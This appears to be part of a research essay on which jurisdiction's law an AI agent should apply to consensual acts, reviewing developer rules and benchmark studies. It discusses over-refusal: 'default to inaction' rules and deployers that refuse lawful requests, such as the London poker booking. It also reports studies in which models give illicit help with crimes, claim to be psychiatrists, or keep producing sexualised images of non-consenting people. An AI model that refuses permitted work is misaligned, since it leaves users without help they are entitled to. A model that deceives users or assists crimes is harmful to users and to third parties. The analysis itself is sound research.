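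The European rules for contracts offer a better model. Article 9(3) of the Rome I Regulation lets a judge give effect to a foreign mandatory rule if it belongs to the country where the contract must be performed and makes that performance unlawful. An agent could adopt a firmer version and refuse whenever the act it is arranging, or its own help, would be a crime where the act is performed. If only other countries ban the act, the agent would at most warn the user. This is narrower than obeying every ban with a link to the case, and it matches what people expect, since anyone who hires a practitioner in Manchester can foresee that English law applies to the work.

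Currie's question about purposes can also help, but only when a ban's reach is unclear. An agent should not use it to excuse itself from a ban that plainly applies, because legislators seldom state one clear purpose, and a model trained to be helpful can nearly always find a purpose that the request does not conflict with.

### Toronto, Manchester and Bristol

The agent may place the cannabis order for the Singaporean in Toronto, because the seller performs it in Canada, where it is lawful. Singapore's ban on his smoking the cannabis does not make the sale unlawful in Canada, but the agent should warn him about the ban. A deployer that ran its service from an office in Singapore would have to refuse him, because its own help might be a crime there.

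The tongue splitting is the easiest case for the borrowed method. The injury, the practitioner's work and the criminal ban are all in England, so the agent should not book it. The answer would be the same if the practitioner were a visitor from Berlin. Under Rome II, German law would then govern the customer's private claim, but the cutting would still be a crime in Manchester, and the check for criminal bans would be the only reason not to book.

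If relatives of the woman in Bristol later claimed compensation for her death, Rome II would probably lead to Swiss law. The European Commission notes that the EU Court has located relatives' losses from a fatal accident in the country of the accident, even when the relatives live elsewhere. Swiss law permits unselfish help, but English law bans the help itself, which she would receive in Bristol. The agent should therefore not submit her application, although an American deployer could dispute whether English criminal law applies to it.

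If she flies to Zurich and asks again, the result depends on where the agent's help takes place. If it takes place at her hotel, Swiss law applies and the agent may submit the form. But *Wunner* treated online games as taking place where the player lives because they have no obvious physical location, and neither does an agent filling in a form. On that reasoning, the help still takes place in England and the agent should refuse. Choice-of-law scholarship has not settled this question, so the developer would have to decide it in advance.

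## What do developers instruct, and can models tell which law applies?

Developers give their models written rules about the law. Most of these rules refer to "applicable" law but give no method for working out which law that is. Tests suggest that models often infer it from the language the user writes in, which is a poor guide to where the user is.

### How OpenAI's rule has changed

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft that May. The draft included the rule "Comply with applicable laws", under which the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". OpenAI noted that legality is often more complex and can depend on where the developer and the user are. By "developer" it meant a customer who builds a product on its models, roughly the deployer in the test cases.

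The note did not settle whether the user's or the deployer's local law applies when the two differ, and it omitted other places whose law may matter more. When the customer in Berlin asks an American company's agent to book a tongue splitting in Manchester, neither the user nor the deployer is in England, so an agent that considered only their locations would miss the law that forbids the procedure. In OpenAI's own example, the model should refuse to advise a shoplifter but tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for. Theft is a crime everywhere, so the example gives no guidance on acts that only some countries forbid.

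In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objected that the rule did not match the law, at least in the United States. American law generally lets people explain how others break the law, so a ban on "facilitating" illegal activity could stop a model from giving lawful information.

OpenAI narrowed the rule in February 2025. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reproduces the new wording, which covers illegal activity by the assistant itself, such as creating unlawful content or "directly taking illegal actions". The change makes a large difference to a chatbot that only answers questions, but less to an agent, whose bookings and payments are actions. However, when an agent books a poker seat for the player in Tokyo, the player commits the main offence and the agent only helps, so a narrow reading of "directly" would allow the booking. It makes more sense to count the help as an illegal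 action wherever a human would commit an offence by giving it.

OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec of October 2025 places its ban on violating laws among the "root" instructions, which no user or deployer can override. A user in Tokyo therefore cannot switch the ban off by declaring that English law governs the conversation. The same version lets OpenAI adapt its models to local law and commits it to being open about significant adaptations in its own consumer products, especially those that affect fundamental human rights. If two root instructions conflict, the model should "default to inaction". This default would not help where inaction is itself unlawful, as when an agent in Manchester breaks British discrimination law by refusing two men a double room.

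OpenAI has kept revising its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) added principles in December for users aged 13 to 17, which matter here because age often decides whether consent counts. OpenAI had already explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post about every update, so a deployer that relies on particular wording has to check the current text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow the Spec. Even a perfect score would show only that a model follows OpenAI's instructions, and a model that tries to comply with applicable law could still pick the wrong country's law.

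### Anthropic on risks people take on themselves

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. The January 2026 version lists the rule of law as one of many values Claude should weigh, alongside people's welfare and autonomy and the safety of vulnerable groups. Claude should also work as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws.

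The constitution deals with consent more directly than the Model Spec's rule on law does. When Claude judges a possible harm, one factor is whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

This is close to Mill's position, except that the advice on autonomy covers only legal activities. Smoking cannabis is legal for a Canadian in Toronto and illegal for anyone in Tokyo. For the Singaporean in Toronto, it is legal under Canadian law but illegal under Singaporean law, and the constitution has no general rule for choosing between them. The broader factor about consent is not limited to legal activities, so a Claude agent could give some weight to a tongue-splitting customer's consent even where the law gives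 it none. Its duty to follow the relevant laws should still prevail in a case as clear as the one in Manchester.

### Usage policies and location blocks

Documents like the Model Spec guide the model, while usage policies bind the customer and can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit real-money gambling. The poker player in London wants to play lawfully with a licensed operator, but booking the seat through an OpenAI model would seem to break the company's terms. OpenAI has in effect chosen one strict gambling standard for all users. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI instead forbids illegal activity and violations of applicable law, which again leaves open whose law applies.

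Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models, did not grant individuals domiciled in the European Union, or companies with their main place of business there, rights to the models that process images. Lawyers would recognise domicile and main place of business as connecting factors. A programmer domiciled in Germany could not avoid the restriction by downloading the model in Boston. The restriction did not cover people who only used products that others had built with the models.

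xAI's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 combined a worldwide rule for the Grok account on X with a geoblock that applied only where pictures of real people in revealing clothing are illegal. To apply the geoblock, xAI had to decide in advance which places those were, and its announcement did not list them. The question is harder than it looks, since statutes differ on whether a picture of someone in underwear or a bikini counts as intimate.

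Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain tested Grok later that month, using photographs of themselves and one another. They reported that it still produced sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, including some where they had told it the person did not consent. So a company can choose a defensible rule and still fail to make its system follow it.

### Language as a substitute for location

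The best evidence on how models choose a legal system comes from *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026). Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as tax, labour protection and freedom of expression, and removed every clue to a country. One prompt was "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They put each prompt to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions, and collected 2,520 responses. A bilingual researcher recorded which country's rules each response assumed, without seeing which model had written it.

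All seven models assumed American law more often when the question was in English, and Chinese law more often when it was in Chinese. How often they assumed a particular country's law depended on the instructions. The table pools the models' results. The last row gives the published averages, and the first two rows are calculated from the separate figures for American and Chinese models.

| Instruction to the model | English questions answered under US law | Chinese questions answered under Chinese law |
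|---|---|---|
| None added | About 24% | About 51% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | About 25% | About 45% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

With no added instruction, most English responses were general explanations or comparisons of several countries. An instruction to give only one answer roughly tripled the share of English responses that relied on American law, but hardly changed the share of Chinese responses that relied on Chinese law. This matters for agents because a chatbot can compare assisted-dying laws in five countries, but an agent has to decide whether to submit the form.

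The results do not show how often real users get the wrong law, because the prompts did not come from real users. An American who asks about unemployment insurance in English is well served by an answer about American rules. The prompts were also much shorter than most real requests, and a commercial product may have access to the user's location when a researcher's prompt does not reveal it. Wang and Suresh do not claim to have found the cause, but they suggest that English texts about taxes or rights often concern American institutions, so a model trained on them learns to default to those institutions.

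The test cases still illustrate the risk. If the woman in Bristol asks in English whether someone may help her to die, a model that defaults to American law might describe Oregon's rules. If the Singaporean in Toronto writes in Chinese, a model might describe China's drug laws. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is or, if it has to answer first, begin by stating which country's rules it is assuming. They accept that constant questions would annoy people and that long comparisons of different countries' laws are hard to read.

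### When the model knows the country

Naming the country helps, but models may still refer to another country's institutions. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on professional ethics in Australian mental health care. The test included 2,612 open questions, each with an instruction to respond "in the context of Australia", but nearly all the models still mentioned American institutions in some of their answers. One reply, for example, gave the telephone number of the American suicide prevention line, which is little use to someone in Australia. Some models also claimed to be psychiatrists, which is a serious mistake where the law lets only a registered professional act on a patient's consent.

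These were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. Their mistake differs from the one Wang and Suresh measured, because these models had the right country but added details from another. An agent could likewise identify Victoria correctly and then follow a procedure it had learned from texts about Oregon.

An older study suggests that giving a model the relevant rules may not be enough either. *SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 2,342 queries about laws and customs in 50 countries. GPT-4-turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, drafted the underlying rules, and people from different parts of the world checked them. Some queries described a breach of a particular country's rule, which the model should point out. Others described conduct without naming a country, and the model should mention places where it could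 cause trouble. A third group invited the model to rank countries' rules or impose one group's rules on another, which it should decline to do. The rest described acceptable conduct and called for an answer without warnings.

None of the 11 models in the main comparison gave the expected kind of response more than 30 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 27 per cent of the time. Based on the published counts of each type of expected response, a model that always gave an ordinary answer would have been right about 31 per cent of the time. Web sources confirmed 56 per cent of the rules that GPT-4o cited in cases about Western countries, but 42 per cent in cases about other countries.

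Yin and colleagues then put the correct rules into GPT-4-turbo's prompt. The share of relevant rules its answers covered rose from 38 to 51 per cent, and its rate of appropriate responses rose from 28.5 to 33 per cent. That is a modest gain for a model that had been given the correct rules. A smaller model that they had trained for the task reached 47 per cent without the rules in its prompt.

Kolt and colleagues propose giving AI systems a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's law. A database can correct a model's ignorance of Japanese gambling law, but the model also has to notice that a request for a poker seat raises a question about that law. The scores are out of date, and newer models are much more capable. Later tests are narrower and more exact. *PsychEthicsBench* covers one profession in one country, and Wang and Suresh test only the step of choosing a jurisdiction.

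### Requests that are plainly illegal

A model may help with an act that it can identify as illegal. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, using requests based on real crimes. They took facts from Chinese and American court judgments, used a model to help rewrite them in the first person, and added a request, such as for help carrying out the crime or inventing an excuse for it. This produced 5,747 instructions covering 269 types of offence. Another model judged the responses of ten widely used models by fixed criteria, with human checks.

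Most of the models avoided giving illicit help in less than 75 per cent of cases in the Chinese test and less than 70 per cent in the American one. GPT-4o did so in about 57 per cent of cases in both. Llama 3.1 did best in the American test, with 85 per cent, but mostly by refusing briefly without explanation. Magistral, a French reasoning model, avoided helping in only 15 per cent of the Chinese cases and 25 per cent of the American ones.

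In both countries, the models avoided helping in fewer than 60 per cent of cases about drugs or illegal gambling. They avoided helping more often with violent crimes and, in the Chinese cases, with crimes that carried long sentences. Models therefore seem least reliable on the offences that willing adults most often commit together. Developers may have concentrated on preventing violence, which is a sensible priority but leaves an agent poorly prepared for laws that forbid a transaction both sides want.

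Wang and colleagues also checked whether each response identified the right kind of legal risk. GPT-4o did so in only 7 per cent of the Chinese cases and 15 per cent of the American ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 74 per cent and 52 per cent respectively. These figures probably understate how often the models detected the risk, because a model can detect an offence without naming it. But a user who receives a refusal without an explanation cannot tell whether the agent has applied the right country's law or misread the request.

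Some models' answers also changed with facts about the user that should not have mattered. GPT-4o gave illicit help more often in the American test when the user appeared not to be white, and more often in the Chinese test when the user appeared to be older. Additional safety training did not reliably improve the results, and some of it made the models more likely to give illicit help.

Nearly all of the study's requests describe conduct that is a crime in the country where the request is made, so the study cannot show whether the models would identify the same conduct as lawful elsewhere. A model that refused every request mentioning gambling would score well on those cases, but it would wrongly refuse the poker player in London.

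### The missing test of consent law

No published study appears to test whether models know when consent makes an act lawful in different legal systems. Wang and Suresh's prompts cover subjects such as tax and public services, which rarely depend on consent. Wang and colleagues used court cases that include gambling and drug offences, but never repeated a request with a location where the act is lawful. The nearest evidence comes from journalists. Investigate Europe compared chatbots' recommendations with casino licences in ten countries, and Reuters told Grok that a person had refused. Neither investigation covered consensual injury or assisted dying.

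A useful test would keep the act and the agreement the same and change only the place. Researchers could ask an agent to book the same tongue splitting in Manchester and in Berlin, or to enter the same poker tournament for a player in London and one in Tokyo. A model that always refuses or always helps would get one answer wrong in every pair. Some pairs should name the place in the request, while others should give it only in a calendar entry or a clinic's address. The test should also record what the agent does as well as what it writes, since a model might explain Japanese law correctly and still pay the Tokyo player's entry fee.

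Lawyers from each country would have to agree on the correct answers, and for some acts they could not. The German position on tongue splitting is only probable, and nobody knows how far English law on assisted suicide applies to an American deployer. A good test would mark such cases as unsettled and reward an agent for recognising that they are.

### Finding out where the user is

Most websites estimate a visitor's location from the IP address. The estimate is accurate for countries but much less so for the smaller areas that often have their own law on consent. MaxMind, an American company that sells location databases, has put its accuracy at 99.8 per cent for countries but nearer 80 or 90 per cent for American states, though a seller's figures deserve some caution. Until 2016, its database assigned about 600 million IP addresses to a farm in Kansas. MaxMind could tell only that these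 addresses were in the United States, so it used a point near the middle of the country. People who thought they had traced a thief or a fraudster came to the farm to confront the residents.

Mobile phones are particularly hard to locate from their internet connections. Networks often send their customers' traffic through a few central gateways, so a phone in Dumfries may appear to be in London. An agent could then apply the English offence of creating intimate fakes to someone in Scotland, which does not have it. When customers travel abroad, their data usually passes through their home country first. The Singaporean in Toronto may therefore appear to be in Singapore when he uses his Singaporean SIM card, and in Canada once he joins the hotel's wifi.

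Satellite positioning is much more accurate. Under an open sky, a phone's location is usually accurate to within about five metres, which is enough to tell Nevada from Utah except right at the border. Licensed American betting apps combine satellite positions with data on nearby wifi networks and checks for software that fakes a location. An agent on a phone could do the same if the user allowed it, but an agent that runs in a data centre needs the user's device to send it a satellite position.

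A location check's accuracy across all users can also mislead. A check that works for 99 per cent of a service's users may do worse for its gamblers, because people who disguise their location often want something that is illegal where they are. Suppose 1,000 people in Britain and 200 in Japan ask an agent for a poker seat, and 120 of those in Japan use a virtual private network that makes them appear to be in London. About 11 per cent of the 1,120 requests that seem to come from Britain would then come from Japan.

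In some cases the agent does not need the user's location. To decide about the tongue splitting, it needs the studio's address, which is on the studio's website. The place where someone will perform the act is often easier to find, and harder to disguise, than the user's location. Location signals don't reveal nationality, so an agent learns that the man in Toronto is Singaporean only from his passport details or from him.

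### Deciding when the law is uncertain

An agent will often have to act without being sure of the facts or the law. It can then compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the act is lawful, *H* the cost of wrongly helping and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing. Suppose also that a correct decision costs nothing. Helping is a mistake only if the act is unlawful, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. Refusing is a mistake only if the act is lawful, so its expected cost is *pR*. Helping is the better choice when

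(1 − *p*)*H* < *pR*, which means *p* > *H*/(*H* + *R*).

If wrongly helping is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, then *H* = 9 and *R* = 1, and the agent should help only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the act is lawful. With the invented poker figures, about 89 per cent of the requests that seem to come from Britain really do. That is just below the threshold, so an agent with no other evidence would refuse them.

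The 90 per cent threshold applies to all the conditions for lawfulness taken together. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure of each of three things: where the user is, that it has read the local law correctly, and that the shop has a licence. If these doubts are independent and all three conditions must hold, the probability that the order is lawful is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. This is below the threshold, so the agent should refuse or find out more.

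A model's probabilities must also be accurate. If it reports 95 per cent confidence in cases where it is right only 80 per cent of the time, this rule will lead it to help at an expected loss of 1.8, when refusing would have had an expected loss of 0.8. Developers could check for this by comparing a model's stated confidence with lawyers' answers to the same questions. Some models assume American law without mentioning it, which suggests that they do not account for the uncertainty at all.

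### When to ask the user

An agent can ask a question before deciding whether to help or refuse. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI wanted models to ask rather than guess when a request was "markedly unclear". That condition is too narrow for legal questions, because a clear request can still leave out a fact that determines which law applies. For example, "Book me a seat in Saturday's tournament" is clear but doesn't include the player's location.

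Suppose a question causes delay and annoyance of size *c*, and the answer settles the matter. Asking is best when *c* is lower than both (1 − *p*)*H* and *pR*. With *H* = 9, *R* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, asking is best when *p* is between 10 per cent and about 99 per cent, so the agent should act without asking only when it is almost certain. If *c* is as high as 0.9, because the question is intrusive or the user is in a hurry, asking is never better than the best alternative.

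People may lie, especially if the question makes it obvious which answer will get them what they want. Suppose *p* is 80 per cent. The expected loss is then 1.8 from helping without asking and 0.8 from refusing. If a quarter of the users whose request is unlawful give a false answer that the agent believes, the expected loss from asking is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 9, or 0.55, so asking is still the best option. If half of them do, it rises to 1.0 and refusing becomes better. The agent can make lying less likely by asking "Where will you be on Saturday?" instead of "Are you in Britain?", and it can check the answer against what it already knows.

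Asking the user helps only if the user knows the answer. The player knows whether he is in Tokyo, but he probably does not know whether Japan's gambling offence covers foreign websites. The agent should check that in the statute or a regulator's guidance, or refer the question to a lawyer. A user's word is also weak evidence that someone else has agreed to appear in an intimate picture, so the agent would have to get an answer from that person. A few typed replies cannot establish that a decision to die is free in the sense German courts require.

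### Whose costs count

The formula doesn't specify how large *H* and *R* are or who bears them. A wrong refusal could leave the woman in Bristol too ill to travel. If that is as bad as wrongly helping her, the agent needs to be only 50 per cent sure that its help is lawful. A company may weigh these harms differently, because it would face any prosecution while she would suffer the harm of a refusal. A deployer that counted only its own losses would set *R* close to zero and refuse almost everything legally doubtful. An instruction to default to inaction has much the same effect, because it treats refusals as harmless.

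The formula can also make an agent too willing to help. If a developer decided that a wrong refusal was 99 times as bad as wrongful help, the agent could assist with acts that were 98 per cent likely to be crimes. It would then be disregarding the law rather than dealing with legal uncertainty. A developer that wants a law-following agent should therefore add a fixed limit, such as never helping when the act is more likely to be unlawful than lawful, however bad each error is estimated to be.
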